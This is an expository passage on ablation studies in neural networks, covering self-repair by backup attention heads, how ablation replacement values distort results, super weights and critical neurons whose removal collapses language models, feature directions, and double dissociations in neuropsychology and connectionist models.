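Ahmad and colleagues studied four models that judged statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations step by step from their value for one statement to their value for its opposite. At each step they measured how much each of 81 later parts (neurons or directions in activation space) contributed to the verdict. If a part switches on, its contribution should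 stay flat and then rise. For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed along a roughly straight line, and a line fitted to three of the steps predicted the contribution at others fairly well. Of these 68, 52 pushed more strongly for the right verdict as the neurons' signal weakened.

The experiment could test ten of the heads from the name task in GPT-2 small. Seven followed the same rule and worked against the name movers in this sense. This is good evidence that repair is gradual. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups contributed more with each additional name mover removed.

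A gradual response does not show that a part opposed the right answer overall in the intact network. Suppose a head's contribution is 1.5 − 0.5λ, where λ is 1 with the signal intact and 0 without it. The head then adds 1.0 to the right answer in the intact network and 1.5 once the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues would call this head a counterweight, while others would call it a backup. The linear relationship also holds only for activations between the values for the two statements, so their method does not show what happens when a whole head is removed and later parts receive inputs outside that range.

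### How the replacement value changes the result

Self-repair may be an artefact of ablation. After a removal, the rest of the network receives a combination of activations that no real input produces and that it was never trained to handle. As with the four-weight network, the damage also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a head outputs 2 for half of all prompts and 4 for the other half, and the network's answer should include exactly that amount. Replacing the head's output with 0 then makes the answer wrong by 2 or 4, while replacing it with the mean, 3, makes the answer wrong by 1.

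| Method | Replacement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 10 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 1 |
| Resample ablation | The head's output for a random other prompt | 2 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the smallest error | 1 |

The same head seems ten times as important with one ablation method as with another. Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024 so that the measured loss would reflect the missing information rather than harm from a badly chosen replacement. In this simple case the best constant is the mean, but it can differ from the mean when later components respond nonlinearly to the replacement.

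Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, because later parts of the model may rely on that average and setting the output to zero would remove it. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because the average over sentences from the name task still contains the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of the solution.

Rushing and Nanda compared zero, mean and resample ablation on a head in the last attention layer of a small Pythia model. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct answer's logit even when the head had been supporting that answer. Since only normalization comes after this head, the entire increase came from the change in scale. For some other heads, the three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

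Ahmad and colleagues show that the same method can also affect different prompts differently. On their scale, a neuron's original activation is +1, its activation for the opposite prompt is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart, setting it to zero puts it at −2, beyond the value for the false statement. If the activations for another pair are 5 and 4, setting the neuron to zero puts it at −9, far outside what normally occurs in the network.

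The choice of replacement therefore affects how much self-repair an experiment finds, and part of what researchers have measured is probably an artefact. Three results suggest that not all of it is:

- When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors fixed, the GPT-2 backups kept about 80% of the importance they had gained from the removal of the name movers.
- They also removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage as removing the name movers. The backups did not stand out afterwards, so the response depends on which heads are missing and not only on how badly the network is disturbed.
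- Gupta and colleagues found repair after they had weakened heads instead of removing them. They rounded the weights of ten heads in a small Pythia model very coarsely. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Was the removed head a cause?

Under the simplest test of causation, something counts as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose a backup contributes nothing while the main head is present but restores the network's answer when that head is removed. The main head then fails the test as a cause of the intact network's answer, because the network would have given the same answer without it.

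Philosophers call this preemption. In a standard example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her throw, but her throw still caused it to break. In overdetermination, both of them throw and the two rocks hit at the same moment. Wang and colleagues describe a network like this, in which two identical circuits are both active and either is enough to produce the answer.

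McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that acts in the intact network or the circuits that compensate for its loss. They suggest looking to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which lets us remove a supposed cause while holding other events as they actually were. In one example, Suzy's throw breaks a bottle, and Billy would have thrown if she had not. If we remove Suzy's throw but still assume that Billy did not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

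Measuring a head's direct effect applies the same test, because it holds every other component at its actual output. By this standard, a head with an inactive backup caused the full 4.0 logits, even if removing the head lowers the logits by only 1.5.

The test gives a different result for overdetermination. If Billy's throw is held fixed, the bottle still breaks without Suzy's, so neither throw passes the test on its own. In the version of the theory that Halpern came to prefer, the two throws together are the cause, and each is part of it. The backups in GPT-2 small fall in between, since they add a little to the answer before the removal and much more after it.

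Suppressors are more like the philosopher Germund Hesslow's 1976 example of contraceptive pills. The pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Their direct effect on the blood can therefore differ from their effect on the overall risk. Likewise, a head that adds 4.0 logits and makes a suppressor subtract 2.5 has a direct effect of 4.0 and a net effect of 1.5.

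Sandra Mitchell raised a related problem for biology in a 2008 paper on causal knowledge. Disabling a gene may have no visible effect because the rest of the regulatory network reorganises. This reorganisation is hard to reconcile with James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which requires mechanisms to be modular, meaning that one causal relation can be changed while the others stay the same. If a knockout changes how other genes behave, the experiment shows how the altered network works but leaves partly open what the gene did in the normal one.

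Artificial networks are modular in one respect. Ablating a head doesn't change the weights in the other components, so each still computes the same function of its inputs. But a summary such as "these three heads move the name and those eight don't" breaks down, because it describes what the heads do only while the others are present. A rule for how one head's output depends on another's can hold both before and after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues attempt to state such rules as straight lines.

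### Alternative routes and storage

Self-repair by backups shows that a network has more than one way to reach an answer, which an experimenter can miss by removing only one part at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in an intact network may not be enough to find a backup. Suppose a network's output is p + (1 − p)b, where p and b are units that both have an activation of 1. A third unit, n, also has an activation of 1 but connects to nothing. While p is present, removing or slightly adjusting either b or n doesn't change the output. Once p is removed, the output equals b and still doesn't depend on n. An experimenter can therefore tell b from n only by testing them with p removed.

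A small total effect is not enough to establish self-repair, because other parts may have been doing the same work all along. For example, induction heads help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a model's five main induction heads reduced this ability but never eliminated it. The reduction ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2 large to 63.7% in another model. GPT-2 large has 720 heads, so the remaining 715 may not have needed to change. Rushing and Nanda's impression was that induction heads do not get repaired.

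Not every ability has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in four models for circuits that represent whether something is animate. After the researchers removed the circuit they found in each model, the same method found no second working circuit. The search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

Even where alternative routes exist, they are not evidence of superposed storage. Suppose each person in the Jets and Sharks network has a spare unit, which the main unit keeps inactive. Storage is still completely local, but destroying Art's main unit activates the spare, which fully restores the output. The pattern associator's storage is superposed, but each of its outputs is a plain sum, so removing an input unit changes an output by exactly what that unit contributed, and there is no self-repair. In this comparison,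 self-repair would indicate local storage.

The name task does not test stored facts, because "Mary" is in the prompt and the heads only have to carry it to the end of the sentence. The backups are therefore a second way of moving information. The prompts that McGrath and colleagues used do require facts that the model learned in training, but attention layers mainly move information. When layer 20 makes up for the loss of layer 18, both may be passing on the same fact from the same place in the network.

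## Small removals that cause general collapse

Language models often compensate for a missing attention head, but many also produce only gibberish when a few particular neurons are removed. This seems to be the opposite of graceful degradation. If a model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights, it is hard to see how losing three neurons could destroy all of it.

### Masking neurons one after another

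Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for such neurons in 21 open language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a short input text 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average. Then they set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is 1 divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the token that comes next. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts as well as one that guesses at random among ten tokens each time.

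Removing seven neurons or fewer was enough to make 13 of the 21 models collapse. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of these models and for the two most resistant ones.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.9 | 22,100 |
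| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and by a little over three in the 72-billion-parameter model, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that the larger figure belongs to the 72-billion-parameter model. Perplexities this large also exaggerate the damage. Llama-3.3 chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so a model with no information about the next token would give each the same probability and have a perplexity of about 128,000. Anything above that shows only how much probability the damaged model puts on wrong tokens.

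The collapse was often sudden. When Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron masked and 0.46 with two. With three masked, its probability was 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens were more likely.

This kind of collapse is common but not universal. Qwen2.5-32B only just passed the tenfold threshold after losing 45 neurons. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise instead, masking even the top 1,000 neurons did not produce it.

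### Outlier dimensions and super weights

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) had already reported this kind of fragility in BERT and related language models from 2018 to 2020. Each layer of these models ends with a normalization step that multiplies each dimension of the output by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. In a few dimensions, both the scaling factor and the bias are unusually large or small, and these outlier dimensions are the same in most layers.

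RoBERTa, a version of BERT, has two such dimensions and 12 layers, so disabling both means setting 48 numbers to zero. This raised its perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600, while zeroing 48 randomly chosen numbers of the same kind left it at about 7. The outliers' positions seem to be an accident of training, since they differ between two published copies of the same BERT design.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model's perplexity rose from 5.7 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. When they kept this "super weight" and instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, perplexity rose only to 6.1 and accuracy fell by one point.

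Most of the models they examined had between one and three super weights, and none had more than six. All were in the matrices that MLP layers use to add their results to the running total. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of "experts" are similarly pivotal in models that divide some of their layers into many such subnetworks and send each token through only some of them.

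### Why a few large activations matter to every input

The super weight in Llama-7B multiplies an already large activation, producing a value far larger than those around it. Mingjie Sun and colleagues had described such "massive activations" earlier in 2024. These activations appear in the same place and have nearly the same size whatever the prompt. Each layer adds to the running total, so the value persists through the later layers. It contains almost no information about the prompt, but the later layers were trained with it present.

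Losing this value could disrupt normalization. Suppose the running total consists of 4,096 numbers, where one is 1,000 and the rest have a typical size of 1. A common form of normalization divides each number by the root mean square of them all, which is about 15.7. Without the large number, the root mean square is about 1, so the others reach the next layer nearly 16 times as large as in training.

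Removing a massive activation could also disrupt attention. The weights that a head gives to different tokens always add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch must still attend to something. Many heads then attend mostly to one uninformative token, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. A massive activation may make that token stand out. Suppose the sink has a score of 5 and nine other tokens have a score of 0. The head converts scores into weights with an exponential function, so the sink gets 94% of the attention and the others share 6%. If removing the activation drops the sink's score to 0, the others share 90%, and the head passes on about 16 times as much irrelevant content.

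The evidence for these mechanisms is partial. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B but restored the large activation, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy, so losing the activation explains only part of the collapse.

Qin and colleagues also multiplied the activations of Llama-3.3-70B's seven critical neurons by various factors, instead of only masking them. The results suggest that the size of the activations matters more than their content.

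| Factor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.5 | 6.1 | 2,194 | 3.9 million | 26 |

Reversing the sign of the neurons' activations did far less harm than setting them to zero. The root mean square depends on the squares of the activations, so reversing their sign doesn't change it. In the rose associator, reversing the sign did more harm than zeroing, because the sign of an input carried the information.

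However, Qin and colleagues report that masking did not change the normalization values in any layer, and they conclude that this rules out numerical instability. A change of exactly zero is surprising when the output has changed completely. They may have compared the learned weights of the normalization step, which masking cannot alter. They leave the connection with attention sinks open.

Qin and colleagues also masked every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Masking any three raised perplexity from 17.9 to between 22.7 and 24.9, while masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. This looks more like redundancy, with any one of the four able to prevent collapse, than the tightly coupled circuit that Qin and colleagues infer, in which each neuron depends on the others. If they were that interdependent, masking one should already do serious damage. The store with ten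 copies showed the same pattern, losing an item only when its last copy was removed.

### Random and chosen removal

Qin and colleagues also masked up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in three models of about 70 billion parameters, and perplexity rose only gradually. Random removal is very unlikely to include every neuron in a small critical set. If a network has 650,000 neurons and collapses only when it loses three particular ones, removing 1,000 at random has about a 4 in a billion chance of including all three.

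Choosing weights by size may not find the critical parts either. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that five models all collapsed when the super weights Yu and colleagues had listed for them were removed. In five other models, removing the two largest weights from the same kind of matrix had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the super weight phenomenon does not apply to all language models.

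But they had also changed the selection method. Qin and colleagues raised perplexity more than tenfold in versions of three of these five models by masking 4 to 11 neurons. Masking a neuron disables many weights at once, so the models may still have no single weight whose removal would cause collapse, but they are vulnerable to small removals. The table shows how much the selection method matters for one of them.

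| Removed from Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the largest weights | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 random attention neurons | 17.9 | 28 on average |
| 1,000 random neurons in one part of the MLP layers | 17.9 | 113 on average |
| Three of the four critical neurons | 17.9 | 23 to 25 |
| All four critical neurons | 17.9 | 1.6 million |

(The first row is for the base model and the others are for the version trained to follow instructions.)

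Whether this network counts as robust or fragile depends on how the experimenter chose what to remove. Pruning studies remove the least important parts first, so a network can perform well in them and still collapse after losing four neurons.

The number of neurons that must be removed to cause collapse can vary widely between networks. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, searched for critical neurons in two models that describe images. LLaVA-1.5 collapsed after losing four or five neurons, depending on which part of the MLP layers they masked. InstructBLIP collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400, depending on the object in the picture. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect on either model.

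Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust, but they ranked LLaVA's neurons by the size of the activation alone and InstructBLIP's by that size multiplied by a gradient, which measures how much a very small change in the activation would affect the output. Gradients can miss critical neurons. Halving the activations of the seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B had little effect, although removing the neurons made the model collapse, and Qin and colleagues failed to find such neurons when they ranked by gradient.

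InstructBLIP's language component is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, which collapses when a single weight is removed. In the models Yu and colleagues checked, super weights stayed in the same places after fine-tuning. InstructBLIP therefore probably has a much smaller critical set than the one Lu and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their method may not find the smallest set.

Lu and colleagues describe the collapse as having two stages. As they masked the first four neurons in LLaVA, a score for how well its descriptions matched pictures of cars fell from 31 to 21, while perplexity hardly changed. Masking a fifth as well raised perplexity from about 2 to more than 8,000. They compare the first stage to expressive aphasia, in which people understand language but struggle to produce it. But they treat scores below 22 as no better than chance, so by the end of that stage the descriptions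 were no longer related to the pictures. The steady perplexity is weak evidence that the model still understood the pictures.

### Gregory's radio

In the 1961 essay *The Brain as an Engineering Problem*, the psychologist Richard Gregory warned against inferring what a part does from what happens without it. Removing a resistor from a radio can make the radio howl, but this does not show that the resistor's function is to suppress howling. The resistor may set the voltage at which an amplifier operates. The remaining parts produce the howl, so identifying the resistor's function requires understanding the circuit.

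Yu and colleagues infer that super weights suppress stopwords (very common words and punctuation marks). After they removed the super weight from Llama-7B, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%.

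But a model that can no longer use the sentence can do little better than predict tokens that are common everywhere, so almost any severe damage might make stopwords more likely predictions. The outlier dimensions may still have some special connection with common words, since *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) traces them to how often different tokens occur.

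Only some of the damaged models that Qin and colleagues studied defaulted to stopwords. Llama-3.3-70B produced rows of backslashes, Llama-3.2-3B often repeated "etto", and Qwen2.5-72B mixed symbols with Chinese characters. By the same reasoning, the critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B would be ones that suppress backslashes.

To show that a super weight suppresses stopwords, researchers would have to trace how it lowers the stopwords' logits in the intact network. They have done this for some of the suppressors involved in self-repair.

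### Necessary parts and stored knowledge

A part of a network is necessary for an item if the network cannot produce the item without it. The part stores all or some of the item only if it would be different had the network learned something else instead, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. Damage to a small area of the brainstem can put a person in a coma, but nobody concludes from this that the person's memories were stored there.

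Llama-7B's super weight is a single 16-bit number, so it can hold at most 16 bits of the model's knowledge. Removing it ruins answers to thousands of questions, so nearly all the knowledge that seems to disappear must be stored elsewhere.

Any kind of store can have a part whose removal causes general collapse. Suppose we multiply every output of the pattern associator by a number g, which is normally 1. Setting g to 0 stops the network from recalling any of its 50 patterns, even though the million connections that store them are unchanged, and setting it back to 1 restores them all. We could add the same multiplier to the Jets and Sharks network, where storage is local. General collapse is then equally likely under either kind of storage, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. It suggests that the removed part supports recall in general, but gives little evidence about where particular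 knowledge is stored.

In real models, too, much of the knowledge survives the collapse. The large activation that Yu and colleagues restored is nearly the same for every prompt, so it cannot contain the answers to particular questions. The answers the model recovered must have depended on knowledge still in the network.

As with pruned models, the damage can look smaller when the model only has to choose among given answers. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. They also tested it on science questions with four options, taking the option with the lowest perplexity as its answer. Its accuracy fell only from 73% to 61%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, but several other models fell close to chance.

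By contrast, the three largest models that Qin and colleagues tested scored zero on seven benchmarks after masking. Two of these benchmarks were multiple-choice tests on which random guessing would score 10% or 25%. The models had to write out their answers in a recognizable form, so the zeros show that they could no longer do this, not whether they had lost the knowledge.

Repair experiments support the same conclusion. *Superweight Surgery*, an informal forum post, describes removing a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to one row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original weight.

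Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's two outlier dimensions before fine-tuning it for a task lowered its scores by less than 3 points on each of nine tests, whereas disabling them after fine-tuning lowered the scores by 9 to 44 points. Such brief training was enough to make up for most of the loss, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the remaining weights, as with the models that Gromov and colleagues healed.

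Weights that a model needs for every input also seem poorly suited to storing new information. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the highest-ranked super weights of OLMo-1B on science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64%, although they tried this only once.

A support function can even look like a specialized store. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one of two outlier dimensions in BERT after fine-tuning, the model's score for judging sentence similarity fell by 23 points, but its score for judging grammar fell by only 2. Disabling the other dimension lowered the similarity score by 4 points and the grammar score by 22. This looks like a double dissociation, but BERT lost little of either ability when the researchers disabled both dimensions before fine-tuning.

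## Selective deficits from removing one feature or region

Removing one feature or region sometimes ruins one ability and leaves others almost untouched, which neuropsychologists call a dissociation. According to *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy* (Goldberg, 1995), the idea that the cortex consists of modules rests on strong dissociations after damage to small areas. Researchers now reason similarly about single neurons and feature directions in language models. BERT's two outlier dimensions show how this reasoning can go wrong, because they looked like specialized stores but supported both abilities.

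### A neuron for French

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven Pythia language models for neurons that respond to a single property of a text. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, and limited each probe to a few neurons. Limiting a probe to one neuron identifies the neuron that best indicates the property by itself. Some neurons were active almost only in one context, such as French text, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

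The researchers then fixed a neuron at zero and measured the model's loss. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000, the loss rose by only 0.2%. Predictions for other kinds of text hardly changed.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 on French, which is a perplexity of about 20. An 8% rise in loss would increase the perplexity to about 25.5, and a 0.2% rise would increase it to about 20.2. Even the small model could still predict French fairly well. The neuron is specialized for French, but most of the information the model uses to predict French must be stored elsewhere.

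The deficit was 40 times smaller in the model with 44 times as many neurons, as expected if the larger model spread the same work across more neurons. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and self-repair may also have reduced the deficit.

If a neuron is active only in French text, setting it to zero changes almost nothing on other text, because its activation there is already near zero. Anyone who had recorded the activations could have predicted this without an ablation. The deficit in French is more informative, because a neuron can be active during French text without affecting the predictions.

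*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) applies a similar search to neurons that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. It replaces their activations with those from other real texts instead of zeros, and also uses mean ablation as a conservative test of whether the neurons are necessary.

Many properties have no dedicated neuron. In an early layer, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. None of the three identified the phrase reliably, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested. Removing one of the three would presumably weaken "social security" slightly along with many other phrases, as expected when features are stored in superposition.

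### A direction for sentiment

A property that is spread over many neurons can still have a direction of its own. If a layer produces n activations, a direction is a list of n weights, one for each activation. Write a for the activations and d for the weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives s, the activation along the direction. To ablate the direction, the experimenter subtracts this part and keeps the rest:

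new a = a − s × d

The activation along d is then zero, while the activation along any direction at right angles to d stays the same.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that represents sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. They used made-up film reviews that differed only in words such as "incredible" and "horrible". One method subtracted the average activation for the negative words from the average for the positive ones. Four other methods gave similar directions, and all the directions involved many dimensions.

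The team then gave Pythia-2.8B real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the intact model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. If chance accuracy is 50%, the removal eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, even though a comma is neither positive nor negative. The model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the comma that follows it. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average lowered accuracy by 19 points, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that one direction.

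This is good evidence that the sentiment direction matters for judging sentiment, but weaker evidence that it matters only for sentiment. The model's running total has 2,560 dimensions, so a random direction typically contains about 1/2,560 of the squared activation, and removing it would rarely do harm. A fairer control would be a direction for an unrelated property, such as grammatical tense, with as much activation as the sentiment direction. To show the deficit is selective, an experimenter would also have to test unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, after removing the sentiment direction.

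Tigges and colleagues raise another doubt themselves. The direction may be a blend of several more specific ones that different sentiment tasks use.

### The same feature, spread out and local

Whether a feature has its own place depends on what counts as a part. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and represents two features, with strengths f and g. The first feature adds 0.1f to every neuron's activation. The second adds 0.1g to the first 50 neurons and subtracts 0.1g from the last 50. The next layer recovers f by multiplying every activation by 0.1 and adding up the results, since the contributions from g cancel. It recovers g the same way, except that it multiplies the last 50 activations by -0.1.

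| What the experimenter removes | Recovered value of f | Recovered value of g |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | f | g |
| The first neuron | 0.99f − 0.01g | 0.99g − 0.01f |
| The first 50 neurons | 0.5f − 0.5g | 0.5g − 0.5f |
| The direction of the first feature | 0 | g |

In an example where two features are spread over the same 100 neurons, removing one neuron removes 1% of each feature's signal and mixes in a little of the other feature. Removing the first feature's direction erases that feature and leaves the second intact. The features are therefore distributed across neurons, but each is local when the parts are directions.

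A feature can also be local among neurons but spread out among directions. Suppose a feature occupies only the first of 100 neurons, and the experimenter divides these neurons' activity into 100 perpendicular directions, each spread equally over all the neurons. Removing any one direction removes only 1% of the feature. Calling a network's storage "distributed" is therefore incomplete without specifying the parts.

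Even the pattern associator, the standard example of superposed storage, has a direction for each item. If we ablate the direction of the first item's input pattern in the network with 50 patterns and 1,000 inputs, the ablation removes that item's entire input, so every output for it is zero. The other 49 patterns barely overlap with the first, and their outputs typically change by about 3% of their normal size. This selective deficit is what one would expect from local storage.

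To get the same result by changing the connections, the experimenter would have to adjust nearly all of the million weights slightly, roughly subtracting the first item's trace from each. Direction ablation can erase one item selectively, even when all the items share the same weights, because each item has its own direction.

It is also easy to find a direction whose removal destroys an ability. Whenever a later part of a network adds up weighted activations, the weights define a direction, and ablating it reduces the sum to zero. It is more informative to find that other abilities survive and that the direction still works on data the researchers did not use to find it. The sentiment direction, for example, was found using made-up sentences and still worked on real reviews.

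Some ways of dividing a network into parts are less arbitrary than others. In an MLP layer, each neuron's activation passes through its own nonlinear function, so Gurnee and colleagues expect single neurons to be meaningful there more often than in the running total, where no dimension has special status. Physical damage also destroys neurons and connections rather than directions. The PDP group's argument from damage was about those physical parts, so finding a feature direction does not refute it.

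### Double dissociation

A single dissociation may mean only that one task is harder than the other. One patient, KT, could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". If irregular words demand more of a single reading system, any damage to that system might affect them first. Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The two cases form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty cannot easily explain. Many psychologists inferred that reading has two modules, a store of known words and a set of rules for pronouncing new ones.

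Medler and colleagues describe the classic case of selective deficits, Broca's and Wernicke's patients. Broca's patients understood speech fairly well but could not speak, while Wernicke's could speak but understood little.

In 1988 the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave a careful defence of inferring separate systems from double dissociations but, as Bullinaria reports, he didn't accept every one as evidence. Two tasks can depend on the same resource in different ways. For example, if r is the fraction of the resource that survives, the score might be r⁴/(r⁴ + (1 − r)⁴) on Task 1 and r on Task 2.

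| Patient | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 99% | 75% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 25% |

Patient A can do better on Task 1 than on Task 2, while Patient B does better on Task 2 than on Task 1, even if both tasks depend on one resource and B has only lost more of it. A clue that this is the case is that A outperforms B on both tasks. If A instead scored 90% on Task 1 and 20% on Task 2, while B scored 20% and 90%, a difference in how much of the resource each has left could not explain the results, as long as having more of it never makes performance worse.

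Shallice also listed arrangements without modules that could produce dissociations, including maps and overlapping regions. A map of the visual field, for instance, is one system, but damage to opposite ends of it causes blindness on opposite sides. He saw no sign at the time, however, that two lesions in a properly distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation, so a strong one would still be evidence of separate systems. Network modellers then set out to show that distributed networks could produce strong double dissociations.

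### Living and nonliving things

Some people with brain damage lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of objects. Warrington and Shallice described four of them in 1984. One, JBR, could identify 6% of the living things and 90% of the nonliving things he was shown in pictures. He said he didn't know when asked to define a parrot, but he called a briefcase a "small case used by students to carry papers". Warrington and McCarthy found the reverse in two people with large strokes. One of them matched spoken words to pictures correctly for 86% of animals but 63% of objects.

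Hillis and Caramazza (1991), in *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, compared two people whose damage was mainly in the left temporal lobe. Words for animals were unusually well preserved in one and unusually impaired in the other. Hillis and Caramazza concluded that the brain organizes word meanings by category.

Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, produced both deficits in a network that separates visual knowledge (how a thing looks) from functional knowledge (what it does or is for), but does not separate categories. Warrington and her colleagues had suggested that living things depend more on visual knowledge. To test this, Farah and McClelland asked students to underline visual or functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. The students found 7.7 visual descriptions for each functional one in definitions of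 living things, but only 1.4 in definitions of nonliving things.

The network had 60 visual and 20 functional units for meaning, 24 units for names and 24 for pictures. It learned ten living and ten nonliving things as random patterns. Living things used an average of about 16 visual and 2 functional units, and nonliving things used about 9 and 7. After training, Farah and McClelland destroyed different fractions of the visual or functional units and tested whether the network could match names with pictures.

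| Units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: nonliving | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: nonliving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

Damage to the network's visual units mainly impaired its performance on living things, and damage to its functional units impaired its performance only on nonliving things. The same pattern appeared in four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units.

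This explanation can also account for why people who lose knowledge of living things often lose facts about their uses and habits as well as their appearance. That wider loss had been an objection to it, because people with damage only to visual knowledge should still know that parrots can talk. In the network, a living thing has so few functional units that they depend on activation from its many visual ones. After nearly all the visual units were removed, the activity of the functional units matched the right pattern only 65% as well as before for living things, compared with 81% for nonliving things.

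Part of the sharp contrast in the table comes from the scoring. Farah and McClelland counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the correct pattern than to any of the other 19, which hides damage until another pattern comes closer. They found hardly any dissociation when they instead measured how well the activity across all the meaning units matched the correct pattern. Destroying 99% of the functional units lowered the match to 40% of its original value for living things and 36% for nonliving things.

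The network does have two separable components, so a double dissociation correctly indicates some internal division. But it would be a mistake to name the components after the impaired categories. Exceptions among the patients support this. Some who had lost knowledge of living things also had trouble with gemstones and fabrics, and one who had lost knowledge of most nonliving things still knew about bridges and windmills. People may know all of these mainly by their appearance.

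The model removes much of the reason to prefer Hillis and Caramazza's explanation on the evidence of these deficits alone. It does not refute that explanation, since a brain with separate stores for living and nonliving things would also produce both deficits. A network that Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues published in 1998 weakens the case further. It separates kinds of features by location but does not separate categories, yet both local and widespread damage can produce category-specific deficits. The results depend mainly on how strongly features tend to occur together within living things and within nonliving things. The network also predicts how such deficits change as Alzheimer's disease progresses.

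### Abstract and concrete words

David Plaut tested the inference on reading. One person with brain damage, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. Another, PW, read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Each read one kind of word better than the other person did, so a single resource cannot easily explain the difference.

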